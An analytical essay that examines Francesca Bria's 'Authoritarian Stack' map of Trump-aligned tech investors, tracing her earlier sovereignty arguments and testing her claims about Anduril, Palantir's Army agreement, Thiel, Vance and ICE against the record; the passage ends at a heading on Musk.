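# Francesca Bria on the tech oligarchy, Musk, Trump and the "Authoritarian Stack"

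## Bria's view of Silicon Valley before the map, 2024 to October 2025

Francesca Bria is an Italian innovation economist and a leading advocate of European digital sovereignty, the ability of a state or the European Union to make its own decisions about the digital systems it relies on. In November 2025 she published "The Authoritarian Stack", an online report and network map of investors and founders around Silicon Valley who support Donald Trump. She accuses them of taking over functions of the state, a claim about particular people and their aims. Two years earlier her complaint was more economic, that Europe buys too much of its technology from abroad. Her texts from the years between show roughly when this complaint grew into the later accusation.

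Bria came to the subject through public office, as Barcelona's chief technology officer from 2015 to 2019 and later as president of Italy's National Innovation Fund, which invests state-backed venture capital in young companies. re:publica's *#rp26 speaker Francesca Bria* (2026), a profile from the Berlin conference on digital society, also lists a seat on the board of the broadcaster RAI and an honorary professorship at University College London. In *Reclaiming Europe's Digital Sovereignty*, an essay for the magazine Noema in autumn 2025, Bria recalls that Barcelona rewrote its purchasing rules to favour open-source software and launched Decidim, an online platform where residents deliberate on city policy. She also helped to start EuroStack, the proposal for Europe to build its own digital infrastructure layer by layer. She therefore has a remedy to promote, and she tends to present it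 alongside her diagnosis.

Engineers call a set of tools a "stack" when each tool depends on the one beneath it. Bria applies the term to whole economies. Chips and energy are at the bottom, followed by networks and cloud computing, then data, AI models and the applications that people see. A hospital's diagnostic program may be made in Europe but depend on a model from California, rented American servers and chips from Taiwan. The owner of any lower layer can raise the price, change the terms or withdraw the service, and the hospital can do little about it. Bria therefore treats sovereignty as a question about infrastructure more than about apps.

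Five men matter to what follows. Peter Thiel made his fortune through PayPal, has the venture capital firm Founders Fund and co-founded the data-analysis company Palantir, according to *Palantir, a Big Tech company at the heart of the Trump administration*. Alex Karp is Palantir's chief executive. Elon Musk owns the rocket and satellite company SpaceX. By January 2025, Trump had picked him to help lead a new Department of Government Efficiency, as Hogg (2025) reported in *Elon Musk eyes €1.5 billion Italy SpaceX deal after confidante Giorgia Meloni*. Marc Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. A chart by EUISS (2025), the EU's security research institute, includes him among technology donors who gave a million dollars or more in the 2024 presidential campaign. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former PayPal executive, became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency.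 *Tech Bros and Total Information Awareness*, a hostile opinion piece from the Vienna institute IWM, groups him with Musk and Thiel.

### Dependence on foreign suppliers

Bria set out her position just before 2024 most clearly in a long interview with the historian Jaime Caro, published in *La más artificial de las inteligencias* (2023), a dossier on AI from the Spanish magazine Minerva. Much of the interview concerns work. Bria describes "algorithmic bosses", software that hires people, assigns tasks and watches them in real time, and she predicts that Silicon Valley's millionaires will pocket the gains. She says Europe must urgently win back its digital sovereignty from powerful corporations. To do this, she proposes a €100 billion European fund with stakes in companies that profit from publicly funded research, a block on foreign takeovers of strategic firms and, if necessary, the nationalisation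 of key networks.

Bria wants a European path between two models, Silicon Valley's "surveillance capitalism" and China's "digital authoritarianism". In 2023, then, she associated authoritarianism with China and faulted Silicon Valley for its commercial practices.

Bria raised the same worry in October 2024 in *European Digital Independence*, a policy chapter for a collection by the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry. Citing the European Commission, she writes that Europe imports more than 80 percent of its digital services and products, and she warns that it risks replacing its old dependence on oil and gas with a digital one. She argues that a few firms hold the data, the computing power and the advanced chips, and that everyone else has to accept their terms. She proposes antitrust measures, publicly funded alternatives and a rule that would stop one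 company from controlling both cloud infrastructure and the AI applications that run on it. She calls EuroStack a political project, but the political questions she raises are about what Europe should build and for whom. The chapter does not describe any attempt to control the American state or mention Musk, Thiel or Trump, and it mentions Chinese firms alongside American ones.

The other half of her case in 2024 concerns foreign law, and her example is the US CLOUD Act. Congress passed it in 2018, after Microsoft had refused to hand over emails stored in Ireland. Any provider under American jurisdiction must now produce data in its possession, custody or control when it receives a valid warrant or court order, even if the data is stored abroad. If a German clinic keeps its records in Frankfurt with an American cloud company, an American prosecutor can serve a warrant on the company without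 involving the clinic or a German court. The company may then have to break either American or EU law, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts such transfers when no international agreement supports them.

Bria's wording in 2024, that the law could mandate access to data without European consent, fits this well. Her later Noema essay is looser, referring to "extraterritorial surveillance requirements" and to American reach over any data that touches a US company. The Act does expose European data to US access, but only through individual orders in criminal investigations, which a provider can contest. It does not itself require a provider to decrypt files that only the customer can unlock.

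### The turn of 2025

For the period between the summer of 2024 and the summer of 2025, no text by Bria that names Musk, Thiel or Trump has come to light in Italian, Spanish, German or English, but this does not show that she ignored them. Her AI Now chapter cites her essay of 28 September 2024, whose title begins "Europe's Clash with Big Tech is not about free speech" and goes on to mention democracy and digital independence. Musk's platform X was then at the centre of that clash, so the essay may well mention him. The title at least shows that she treated the conflict with the platforms as one about democracy before Trump's re-election.

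*EuroStack* (Bria, Timmers and Gernone, 2025), a report for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, set out the full plan in February 2025, a month after Trump's inauguration. Bria's tone is new in an interview about the report, DLD's *Meet the EuroStack*. She rejects a future that belongs to "the big tech oligarchy" and complains that the value Europe creates goes abroad and produces "all these billionaires that we see now running the world", though she names none of them. As before, she treats the billionaires' power as a consequence of Europe's trade deficit, which pays for it. Her talk at the 2025 re:publica conference, to judge by the summary in re:publica's *Europe's digital future*, still set Europe against the technology giants of both the United States and China.

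The Noema essay, published around the end of September, is the first of these texts in which she names the men and attributes a purpose to them.

Most of it restates the older argument with more history. Bria writes that European firms own just 4% of the world's cloud infrastructure, and she blames economic doctrine. For three decades, European governments restricted state aid and rejected industrial policy. The EU's deficit rules discouraged long-term investment, and its competition policy prevented European champions from forming while American firms grew into monopolies. Washington advocated free markets, but public bodies such as NASA and the military research agency DARPA gave American firms long-term funding and a guaranteed customer. European start-ups that succeed anyway often take American venture capital and leave Europe.

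She uses this to map chokepoints. China processes 90% of the world's rare earths. The Taiwanese company TSMC has 64% of the capacity for making chips to other firms' designs, and Europe's share has fallen to 8%. American companies dominate cloud computing and AI models.

She could have written the argument up to this point in 2024. She then argues that American control now comes with an ideology. Trump has issued orders barring "woke AI" from federal purchasing, promised in his AI Action Plan to export America's whole technology stack to its allies, and threatened substantial tariffs on countries that regulate American technology firms. Europe therefore cannot regulate its own market without being punished. She adds that a single executive order could cut off systems on which European industries, hospitals and elections depend. That danger is separate from the CLOUD Act, and Europe would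 still face it even if it solved the problem of access to its data.

Bria only then turns to what she calls "an authoritarian political project". Her evidence starts with the Pentagon, which commissions technology executives as officers through a programme called Detachment 201. Palantir has a $10 billion Army contract, and executives of the weapons maker Anduril rotate into senior Pentagon posts. In her reading, Karp's manifesto, *The Technological Republic*, fuses Silicon Valley libertarianism with authoritarian nationalism. Musk restricted Ukraine's use of his Starlink satellites on his own authority, and Thiel steers ideological allies into government. She concludes that every major AI lab now depends on people and institutions opposed to democratic governance.

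That last sentence is much too strong for the evidence before it. A chief executive wrote a book, an owner limited a service during a war, and an investor found positions for his friends. These are different sorts of act, and Bria does not show in the essay that the three men coordinate. She offers nothing specific about the AI labs. "Project" implies a plan, but in September 2025 she had only a list of examples. The map that followed in November was her attempt to show the connections.

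Judging by the dated texts, Bria's emphasis changed between February and September 2025. Events explain much of the change. She could not have cited the Army contract, the orders or the tariff threats in the AI Now chapter, because the contract dates from late July 2025, as she notes in a later article for the Rosa Luxemburg Foundation, and the rest belong to Trump's second term. But Musk's Starlink decisions and Thiel's political patronage were already well known by 2024. The main change in these men's position was the government they now had access to. Genre probably accounts for some of the rest of the shift. The 2024 chapter and the February report are policy papers, a genre that depends on support in Brussels, while the Noema essay is a polemic against a man who had attacked her friends. Even in that essay, the political project takes up only one of nine sections.

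### The exchange with Benjamin Bratton

The man was Benjamin Bratton, a theorist of technology at the University of California, San Diego, who also directs a programme at the Berggruen Institute, Noema's publisher. Bria had invited him to a panel on EuroStack that she organised with the curator José Luis de Vicente at the Venice Architecture Biennale. The other speakers were the writers Evgeny Morozov and Kate Crawford and the architect Marina Otero Verzier, all critics of the AI industry. Bratton writes in *Is European AI A Lost Cause?* that he was the only panellist who wanted to build a European stack. Otero Verzier, somewhat jokingly, summed up her position as "communism". His essay was out by 30 September 2025, when HOLO published a short notice of it, *Benjamin Bratton Accuses EU Regulators of AI Abolitionism*.

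Bratton agrees that Europe is dependent but blames Europe for it. He argues that regulation and "paralysis by consensus" held back its engineers, while a "Critique Industry" of academics and commentators made the delay seem wise. Talent left, and American and Chinese platforms filled the gap. He compares this to what happened with nuclear power. West German protesters in the 1970s feared a new technology and helped to stop it. Germany became dependent on Russian gas and now emits seven times as much carbon dioxide per unit of electricity as France. He finds the same vocabulary ("extractive", "techno-fascist") in today's writing about AI.

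He also thinks Bria's plan is out of date. He says it draws on his own 2015 book *The Stack* and treats AI as one last layer on top of an older kind of computing, whereas a future stack would have AI at its centre. He argues that Europe should put its effort into diffusion, getting AI into the hands of the whole population, and not only into new infrastructure. His examples of European success are open-source projects such as Linux and Python, which do nothing for a state that wants control because anyone anywhere can use them.

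The dates don't fit this explanation of how Europe became dependent. Bratton writes that Europe should have built Bria's stack fifteen years ago, which puts the failure at around 2010. The GDPR took effect in 2018 and the AI Act entered into force in 2024, so neither law can have caused Europe to miss the cloud. The AI Act may yet hold back European AI, and Bratton cites economists who expect EU rules to cut AI investment by 20% over four years. He could instead blame an older culture of caution, with these laws as its latest product, but his own examples weaken that argument too. The most vivid hostility to AI in his essay comes from colleagues on a faculty committee in San Diego, and many of the critics he lists work in the United States, so if academic critique could stifle an industry, it should have stifled California's first.

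Bria's account fits the timing better, since the deficit rules and the limits on state aid predate the cloud companies. Its weakness is that Europe has since found public money, but the money has done little to reduce its dependence. In the AI Now chapter, Bria notes that the EU's pandemic recovery programme raised more than €800 billion, with over a fifth for digital purposes, and asks whether some of it strengthened the existing giants' hold. She also concedes that Gaia-X, the European cloud initiative, had limited success. Austerity cannot explain those results, so the way Europe spends and buys must be part of the cause, and Bratton's complaint about endless working groups deserves more attention than she gives it.

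Bria and Bratton mostly address different questions about regulation. Bria argues that Trump would not threaten the officials who enforce European rules if those rules were useless. His threats are a fair sign that the rules burden American companies, but they don't show whether the rules helped any European company grow, which was Bratton's point. Bria blames weak enforcement and the lack of a large-scale industrial policy.

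Bratton and Bria disagree mainly about ownership. Bratton expects most of the value of AI to come from using it, so he thinks a European with cheap access to a good model is well off whoever owns it. Bria answers that diffusion without control only distributes dependency more efficiently. Which of them is right depends on how likely the owners, or the government above them, are to use their power against European users. Bratton barely considers this. He grants that Trump's erratic treatment of Europe has prompted a change of strategy, and he likens talk of digital colonisation to xenophobia, but he does not discuss Karp, Thiel or Palantir. Bria's claim about a political project therefore went unanswered in the exchange. That claim gives Europeans more reason to fear their dependence, but it does not explain how they became dependent.

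Cybernetic Forests' *Is the Media Studies Cabal in the Room With Us Right Now?* replied to Bratton on different grounds, arguing that a philosophy of technology cut off from the technology's material effects has limited use. Noema followed up with *AI Acceleration Vs. Precaution*, in which its editor-in-chief, Gardels, set long extracts from Bratton's and Bria's essays side by side. He agrees with Bratton that Europe will fall hopelessly behind if it stalls, and with Bria that changing course will get harder as the superpowers' kind of AI takes hold. He recommends living with the tension. But the "precaution" in his title misdescribes Bria's position. She wants Europe to build a great deal, quickly and with public money, but not on infrastructure that somebody else owns.

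Bria conceded more to Bratton's side in person than she had in print. At the MozFest festival in Barcelona on 8 November 2025, the moderator asked what was wrong with current regulation. "Almost everything," Bria replied, because Europe had spent five years writing laws that it was not really enforcing (transcript, archive.tw, 2025). She also contrasted democratic sovereignty with "privatized sovereignty", her term for core powers of the state passing to private owners of infrastructure. Her examples were private digital currencies that escape central banks and US deportation systems that run on Palantir's software. She had also changed the contrast she drew in 2023, and now placed Europe between China's "panopticon" and a Silicon Valley model that she called techno-authoritarian.

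## The Authoritarian Stack project of November 2025: its argument and its method

Bria released the project at the start of November 2025, about a month after the Noema essay. Bria (2025) described it on Bluesky as "an interactive investigation and open data platform" meant to expose tech authoritarianism and "mobilize collective power" against it.

Bria writes in *The Authoritarian Stack*, her article for the Rosa Luxemburg Foundation, that the project has three parts. An illustrated long read begins with the US Army's $10 billion agreement with Palantir. An interactive map shows the ties between companies, funds and political actors. A "policy syllabus" is an annotated reading list for journalists, campaigners and policymakers, arranged by worldview, sector and case study.

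The long read argues that governments used to set the standards that their suppliers met, but that Palantir's way of organising data now determines what federal agencies can see and decide. A company in that position doesn't need to win an election or even lobby very hard, because the state can't work without it. Bria calls the result privatised sovereignty.

### Who made it and who paid

Engage!'s blog post *The Authoritarian Stack 2* copies long passages of the report, including the credits. Bria led the project and did the research and editing with the journalist José Bautista. The Autonomy Institute, a British think tank, analysed the data, and a group called xof-research.org designed the map. Civic Tech Field Guide's *XOF Research* describes the group as an open-source intelligence organisation, which works from publicly available information. It lists no other project by the group,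 so readers can't judge the map by the group's earlier work.

The Friedrich Ebert Foundation (FES), which is close to Germany's Social Democrats, funded the project, with further support from the Rosa Luxemburg Foundation, which is close to the Left Party. Such foundations are legally separate from their parties and live largely on federal grants. According to FES Future of Work's *The Authoritarian Stack*, FES staff took the findings to politicians and ministries in Berlin in March 2026 to warn against depending on infrastructure run by "autocrats with a reactionary political agenda". A week after the launch, German Missions in Canada's *Silicon Valley’s New Empires* (2025) had already repeated much of the text almost without reservation. Publication on an official website gave the project more reach but added no new evidence.

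Bria also has a stake in the conclusion. re:publica lists her as a senior fellow at Stiftung Mercator, a German foundation, where she leads the EuroStack Initiative, and as a board member of the European Innovation Council, which funds European start-ups. The launch notice, FES Future of Work's *The Authoritarian Stack* (2025), recommends EuroStack as the answer to the danger, a proposal she had published nine months before the map.

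None of this makes any finding false. Anyone who distrusts a German party foundation can check an Army contract in American records. The ties matter more for choices that are harder to check, such as whom to put on the map and which relationships to call alliances. Bria's interest gives her a reason to make American suppliers look hostile and impossible to control. An exact account of how she made those choices would be the best protection against suspicion of bias.

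### Five layers and five domains

Bria's map sorts its actors and links into five layers: doctrine, regulation, capital, infrastructure, and key sectors such as defence, aerospace and energy. In the long read, she separately describes five domains in which private firms are taking over state functions: data, defence, space, energy and money.

The layers describe how the takeover is supposed to work, and the domains are what the state loses. A venture fund that finances a drone maker belongs to the capital layer, while the drone maker might appear under infrastructure or key sectors. The domain at stake for both is defence. Energy and defence appear in both lists, which makes the two harder to tell apart. The German diplomats' summary adds to the confusion by listing another five: welfare, policing, health care, elections and critical infrastructure.

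The word "stack" also fits the layers poorly. A cloud service stops when its chips do, but capital doesn't depend on doctrine in this way. Without anti-democratic blogs, the venture funds would still have money and the Pentagon would still want drones. Bria says her stack is "not a metaphor", but in the same sentence she names only four layers and leaves out the key sectors. The layers are more useful as headings for sorting evidence, and whether one layer drives another is a separate question.

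### The three doctrines

The Dark Enlightenment is the most openly anti-democratic of the doctrines she names. The blogger Curtis Yarvin began to set it out in the late 2000s, according to the *Dark Enlightenment* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, which is copied from Wikipedia. The philosopher Nick Land coined the movement's name and tied it to his accelerationism, which welcomes runaway technological change. Its followers believe that a "Cathedral", made up chiefly of universities and the press, steers public opinion towards progressive causes. Yarvin wants a chief executive to run the state like a company, and residents could move away but not vote. FES, which has its roots in the labour movement, sees the same idea in workplaces where employees may resign but have no say.

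Effective accelerationism began online in 2022. Its supporters want technology, especially AI, to advance as fast as possible and consider most attempts to slow it harmful. Andreessen became their most prominent ally when he published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. Third Bit (2026) notes that his list of the movement's heroes includes F. T. Marinetti, the Italian futurist who later co-wrote the Fascist manifesto of 1919. The list also includes Land. But people can be impatient with regulators without wanting to abolish elections, and Bria's description of the movement, "faith in speed over consensus", also fits many ordinary business people.

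Bria uses "crypto-anarcho-capitalism" to mean the wish to replace the state with markets, using digital currencies that no central bank controls. An early source, the 1997 book *The Sovereign Individual*, predicted that the nation-state would break up into small competing sovereignties. The investor Balaji Srinivasan later proposed "network states", communities that form online and then acquire land. China Heritage's *Contra Trump* describes two routes to them in his work: "Exit", in which people leave democratic societies and found new countries on private land, and "Voice", in which they use wealth and technology to take over existing governments.

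Bria calls the formation "ideologically coherent", which is one of her weaker claims. Yarvin wants a more powerful sovereign, while anarcho-capitalists want none. Karp fits neither camp. In passages from *The Technological Republic* quoted in Liberties' *Our Straussian Techocracy*, he scolds founders who treat the United States as "a dying empire" and calls for a return to the Cold War, when scientists served a national project. Someone who hopes the nation-state will dissolve has little reason to help rearm it. The Ideas Letter's *The New Legislators of Silicon Valley* also finds that the founders' ideas often come from distinct philosophical traditions. Astra Taylor, who has written a book with Naomi Klein on the same alliance and shares much of Bria's alarm, calls the far right "a fractious movement" in the interview *Astra Taylor on Big Tech, Fascism and Reclaiming Democratic Power* (Taylor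 and Desikan, 2026).

Bria can find a partial reply in Srinivasan's "Voice", since people who want to escape the state may find it useful to run it first. Supporters of the doctrines also share a contempt for regulators and a belief that founders should make more of the decisions. That may be enough for an alliance, but such an alliance can break up once its members have to choose what to do with power.

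### The loop, tested on Anduril

In Bria's account, the layers form a loop. Ideology justifies investment, and the investors gain power over the state. That power brings them contracts, which pay for infrastructure. Governments come to depend on the infrastructure, and its owners use their profits to pay for more ideology. In a shorter version of the loop, ideology "fuels" venture capital. This is a stronger claim than saying ideology justifies investment, because people can find a justification after they have decided to invest.

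Anduril is a useful test because it is young and Bria names it throughout. Palmer Luckey founded it in 2017 with four others, three of whom had worked at Palantir. One of them, Trae Stephens, is also a partner at Thiel's Founders Fund, which has invested in Anduril from the beginning. Andreessen Horowitz also invested. In June 2025 Anduril raised $2.5 billion at a valuation of $30.5 billion, including $1 billion from Founders Fund.

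The investments are documented, but the role of ideology in them is an inference. Andreessen Horowitz promotes weapons as a cause, under the label "American Dynamism". In The New Yorker, Emma Green profiled Katherine Boyle, a venture capitalist who argues that building weapons, rockets and nuclear plants for America is good for families. Vice-President Vance got a standing ovation at the firm's American Dynamism summit. But this is patriotism, and it owes little to the three doctrines. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz have also given commercial reasons for their politics. Programmable Mutter's *Silicon Valley and the Second American Century* quotes their complaint that a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains would "absolutely kill" start-ups and the venture capital industry. When Anduril raised $1.5 billion in August 2024, the new investors included Fidelity and Baillie Gifford,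 which manage ordinary people's savings. Presumably they expected to make money, and Founders Fund may have bought its shares for the same reason.

The evidence that investment then won power over the state is mixed. In September 2025 the Senate confirmed Michael Obadal, a retired Army officer and Anduril director, as under secretary of the Army, the service's second-highest civilian post. This is a real conflict of interest because Anduril sells to the Army. Fortune (2024), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Stephens himself was a candidate for deputy secretary of defence, but Trump gave that job to Stephen Feinberg, a private equity investor from outside Thiel's circle. A map of appointments does not show unsuccessful candidacies like this one. Anduril has also lobbied openly, including with a 7,000-word call for the Pentagon to change how it buys technology (Bulletin of the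 Atomic Scientists, 2026). The company may want that change out of self-interest and still be right about it, since complaints about slow Pentagon purchasing are much older than Anduril.

The weakest part of Bria's case about Anduril is the claim that political power leads to contracts, because the company was winning large orders before its political allies came to power. US Special Operations Command chose it for counter-drone work in January 2022, in a contract worth up to $968 million over ten years. In April 2024 the Air Force picked it as one of two companies to build prototypes of an uncrewed fighter. Joe Biden was president both times. The Marine Corps awarded it another counter-drone contract, worth up to $642 million over ten years, in March 2025, six months before Obadal took office. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had meanwhile given every army a reason to buy drones and defences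 against them. Anduril may still have had friends in the Pentagon throughout, and later contracts may look different.

The next step, from contracts to infrastructure, is well documented. The federal government pays for surveillance towers on the Mexican border and for counter-drone systems at military bases, which Anduril connects through its own software, Lattice. Private investors pay for some of the rest, sometimes building first in the hope of orders. In January 2025, for example, Anduril announced a weapons factory in Ohio that would cost about $1 billion.

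In November 2025 there was little sign that the Pentagon could not do without Anduril. The Air Force had General Atomics as a second supplier for its uncrewed fighter. Earlier that year the Army had let Anduril take over Microsoft's contract for combat headsets, which had a ceiling of about $22 billion, so even a much bigger company was replaceable. Anduril's Lattice software could change this. If one company's software links every sensor and weapon on a base, replacing that company means rebuilding the connections, which gets more expensive with each device. Bria's wording suggests that she is partly forecasting. In a passage reproduced by the blog (Roughly) Daily, she writes that the transformation is irreversible "once Anduril's drones are NATO standard", but a few lines later she writes as if the transfer of sovereignty were nearly complete.

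Anduril's valuation more than doubled in the ten months to June 2025, to about thirty times its 2024 revenue of roughly $1 billion. That price reflects hopes of future orders, and shareholders in a private company can't easily turn their gains into cash, so it is hard to show that profits from Anduril have paid for more ideology. Thiel gave $15 million to Vance's Senate campaign in 2022, but he was already rich from PayPal, Facebook and Palantir.

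Olivier Jutel of the University of Otago describes the same people as Bria but would reverse this part of the loop. He told the podcast The Nerd Reich that many venture funds perform badly, and that their leaders are turning to radical politics and war technology as a result. If he is right, poor returns drive the ideology, and the funds need the state to rescue them.

The loop also leaves out what the state wanted. According to the London Review of Books, Palantir's seed money came from In-Q-Tel, in effect the CIA's venture capital firm. Bria might answer that a loop can start anywhere. But if American agencies set out to create these suppliers, "capture" is the wrong word for at least the beginning, and officials who wanted what the companies were selling bear much of the responsibility.

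### What the map can show

FES counted 245 actors in the dataset, both at the launch and on a page it updated after March 2026. The German diplomats and Civic Tech Field Guide's *The Authoritarian Stack* give "over 250", and Bria wrote "more than 200". The simplest explanation is that the team kept adding names while other people rounded. A difference of ten actors doesn't affect the argument, though a dated list of changes would explain the discrepancy.

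The figure of $45 billion in "documented financial flows" is a bigger problem. Neither FES nor Bria, in her article, breaks it down. It could combine investments, contracts and political donations, which are very different things. A donation can be much smaller than an investment or a contract and still matter more politically. The headline figure for a contract is also often a ceiling that the government may never reach. If the team counted ceilings, the Army's Palantir agreement and the headset contract alone would supply $32 billion of the $45 billion, most of it not yet spent. The total also isn't large by the standards of the arms trade, since Lockheed Martin sold the US government about $50 billion worth of goods and services in 2024 alone.

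FES also advertises "thousands of verified connections", again without defining the term. The 245 actors form 29,890 possible pairs, and even 2,000 links, each joining a different pair, would give each actor an average of sixteen. Bria describes the links as "evidence-linked" and lists four kinds: capital flows, government contracts, ideological alliances and institutional capture. Researchers can verify an investment or a contract from a filing, but they have to judge whether an ideological alliance exists, since two people may praise the same book and want different things. Institutional capture is what the map is meant to demonstrate, so a researcher who enters it as a link has assumed the conclusion.

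It is not clear whether outsiders can rework the data. FES directs readers to the project's website for the "full report and dataset", and the Civic Tech Field Guide marks the project as open source, but neither mentions a file to download. The German diplomats reproduced an infographic under a Creative Commons licence that forbids sharing altered versions. That is reasonable for an infographic, but if the same terms covered the data, a critic could not publish a corrected copy.

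Other political databases use fuller methods. ISD's *The Authoritarian Interference Tracker and Its Data* defines which actors count as state-sponsored and sorts their actions into five types. The definition includes actors in "material alignment" with Russia, China or Iran, which is rather loose, but readers can see the criterion and dispute it. An earlier version from the Alliance for Securing Democracy included only incidents credibly and publicly attributed to Russian-linked entities. The database in Stahl's *Interference 2020* scores every allegation for credibility, bias, evidence, transparency and impact. Scores like these would help Bria's readers distinguish audited investments from supposedly shared views.

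Even with perfect data, the project would have a selection problem. Researchers who pick actors for their ties to Thiel, Musk or the Pentagon will find a dense network because of how they picked them. A similar search starting from Lockheed Martin, or from the Democratic Party's donors in Silicon Valley, would also turn up plenty of investors, former officials and contracts. Bria says the network she maps is faster and more ideological than the old military-industrial complex. To test that, she would need to map the older network by the same rules and compare the two.

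A line on the map doesn't show who can give orders to whom, either. Founders Fund invested early in SpaceX, but that doesn't let Thiel decide where Musk switches off Starlink. To show control, a researcher would need evidence of voting rights, contract terms or instructions that were obeyed. Lines also tend to outlast the relationships they record. Musk's donations to Trump's campaign look the same on a map before and after the two men's public quarrel of June 2025.

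The choice of actors also limits what the map can show about causes. Because it centres on technology, it can't show how much of the money behind Trump's politics came from that sector. *Digital Fascism and Digital Capitalism*, published in the journal tripleC, blames financial, fossil-fuel and transport capital as well as digital firms for funding authoritarian politics. In *Good-for-Nothing Entrepreneurs* (2025), the economist Wim Naudé finds a strong correlation in the West between inequality, the rise of tech billionaires and the erosion of democracy. His data can show a broader pattern than Bria's, but not what Palantir or Anduril did to bring it about.

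Bria's method doesn't support her claim that the Authoritarian Tech Right "has a plan". Evidence of a common plan would include agreements, messages, or investors giving up profit for the cause. Shared interest explains most of the ties at Anduril as well as a plan would, because Founders Fund and Luckey both gain when the Pentagon buys more drones. Her case about state capture doesn't require a plan, though, since investors who each pursue their own profit could still leave a government dependent on a handful of companies.

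## The American claims against the record, July 2025 to November 2026

Most of Bria's claims about the United States concern contracts, donations and appointments, which readers can check independently of her map. She relies most on the Army's agreement with Palantir.

### The Army agreement

Bria says in the long read, quoted in beSpacific's *How Tech Billionaires Are Building a Post-Democratic America*, that the Army "quietly signed away a piece of its sovereignty". In her article for the Rosa Luxemburg Foundation, she writes more specifically that the $10 billion deal gave Palantir control over systems for battlefield intelligence, logistics, homeland security and immigration control, and so "transferred core sovereign security functions" to a private company.

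The U.S. Army (2025) issued a press release on the day of the award, 31 July 2025, so "quietly" is wrong. The $10 billion is a cap on what the Army and other Defense Department agencies may buy over up to ten years, and the agreement commits them to far less. It replaced 75 existing contracts. Palantir was the main contractor on 15 of them and a subcontractor on the other 60, where the Army had been paying fees to middlemen. Most of the deal therefore changed how the Army paid for software it already used.

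Danielle Moyer, a senior Army contracting official, said in Breaking Defense's *Army consolidates dozens of Palantir software contracts into one deal* (2025) that the Army can also stop buying "without any repercussions" if a competitor offers something better, once it has paid a guaranteed minimum, which she did not disclose. She added that it orders single items from a price list instead of whole packages. Immigration control does not belong in Bria's description, because the immigration enforcement agency, ICE, is part of the Department of Homeland Security and has its own contracts with Palantir.

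Bria is therefore wrong that this agreement transferred sovereign functions. Her case would be stronger if it were about dependence. A legal right to stop using Palantir's software does little for an army that can't work without it, and the 75 separate contracts suggest that it was already hard to avoid. Bulk agreements like this one are ordinary. According to Lynch (2026), in *Smarter Acquisition*, the Army signed 14 in eight months, replacing 118 contracts. But if that count includes Palantir's 75, as the dates suggest, Palantir's share was unusually large, since the other 13 agreements replaced only 43 contracts between them.

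Lynch adds that orders going beyond the old contracts are open to competition unless officials approve a justification for using a single supplier. The frequency of those approvals and the money agencies actually commit would both be better measures of capture than the $10 billion. In the newsletter *The Operating System*, crdenis puts Palantir's federal total at $541 million in the 2024 fiscal year and $970.5 million in 2025. The 2025 total is 79 percent higher, but still less than a tenth of the $10 billion Bria starts from.

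### Thiel's sentence

Bria adds that Palantir's founder "has openly declared that 'freedom and democracy are no longer compatible'". Thiel actually wrote, in his Cato Unbound essay *The Education of a Libertarian*, "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible." He was describing a change in his own view, but Bria's wording has him saying that freedom and democracy have stopped being compatible. The meaning is close enough, though she shouldn't have put her version in quotation marks. Her omission of the date matters more, since Thiel published the essay in April 2009, during the financial crisis and sixteen years before the Army agreement.

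Peter Thiel had given up hope that voters would choose free markets. He wrote that the growth in welfare recipients and votes for women had made "capitalist democracy" a contradiction in terms. After readers objected, he added in *Your Suffrage Isn't in Danger. Your Other Rights Are* (Cato Unbound, 2009) that no class of people should lose the vote, but that he had "little hope that voting will make things better".

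Bria is right about Thiel's low opinion of democracy, but in 2009 he wanted libertarians to escape from politics "in all its forms", and he suggested the internet, outer space and settlements on the ocean. He proposed nothing about armies or police, and he did not mention Palantir, which he had already co-founded. One passage supports Bria's inclusion of money among her five domains. In it, Thiel recalls that PayPal's founding vision was a currency free from government control, "the end of monetary sovereignty, as it were".

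Thiel later entered the politics he had told others to abandon. Chait (2016), in *Peter Thiel and the Authoritarian-Libertarian Alliance for Trump*, notes that Thiel endorsed Trump at the Republican convention and gave more than a million dollars to help elect him. Chait reads this as a more practical form of the same beliefs. Even if Chait is right, Thiel must have changed his mind about whether politics was futile, so an essay from before that change is weak evidence of what he wants now.

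### Vance, the Army's new officers and ICE

J.D. Vance was Thiel's most successful political bet. Bria writes that Vance "rose to power" after Thiel put $15 million into his 2022 Senate campaign. The project's website, quoted in The Nerd Reich's *Tech's 'Authoritarian Stack'*, says the money "propelled" him to the vice-presidency. Press reports at the time gave the same sum, although Thiel paid it to a super PAC, a group that can spend without limit if it stays formally separate from the candidate. The money helped Vance, a first-time candidate, win the seat, but he also needed Trump's endorsement in the primary. Two years later Trump chose him as running mate, and could have chosen someone else.

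Bria's next example is Detachment 201, through which, she says, the Pentagon commissions executives "directly into military ranks". The Army did commission four executives as part-time reserve officers in June 2025, a month before the Palantir agreement. Bria gets some of their jobs wrong. Andrew Bosworth is Meta's chief technology officer, not its AI chief, and of the two men she calls OpenAI product leads, only Kevin Weil held such a job. Four reservists don't amount to the "structural merger" of government and industry that she describes. Still, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, now holds a commission in a service that buys from his company. That is a conflict of interest however few days he serves, even though most of the business in the July agreement predated his commission.

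Bria's claim about ICE is the best supported and, if anything, understates the scale. She writes that the agency gave Palantir $30 million in April 2025 to build ImmigrationOS, a system for choosing people to deport, finding them and tracking those who leave on their own. The newsletter by crdenis puts the figure at $29.9 million, for one order within a family of contracts worth more than $145 million. It lists the data involved as passport, Social Security and tax records, licence plates and facial recognition.

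It is less clear what the contract proves. ICE has used Palantir's software since Barack Obama was president. Trump campaigned on mass deportation, and his officials decide whom to deport. The system gives the government more power over people in the United States, which should worry anyone in those databases. But "privatised sovereignty" is an odd description of a state that has become stronger. Palantir gains if ICE can no longer do the work without it, but the size of the contract doesn't show whether ICE is that dependent.

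Bria also writes that Stephen Miller, the White House deputy chief of staff behind the deportation policy, "reportedly holds up to 250,000 dollars" in Palantir stock. She names no source in the article. Federal officials disclose their assets in ranges, including $100,001 to $250,000, so her figure is probably the top of that range. If she is right, Miller has a personal interest in the company's contracts, but that would hardly explain the policy, which he had wanted for years.

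### Musk inside and outside the government

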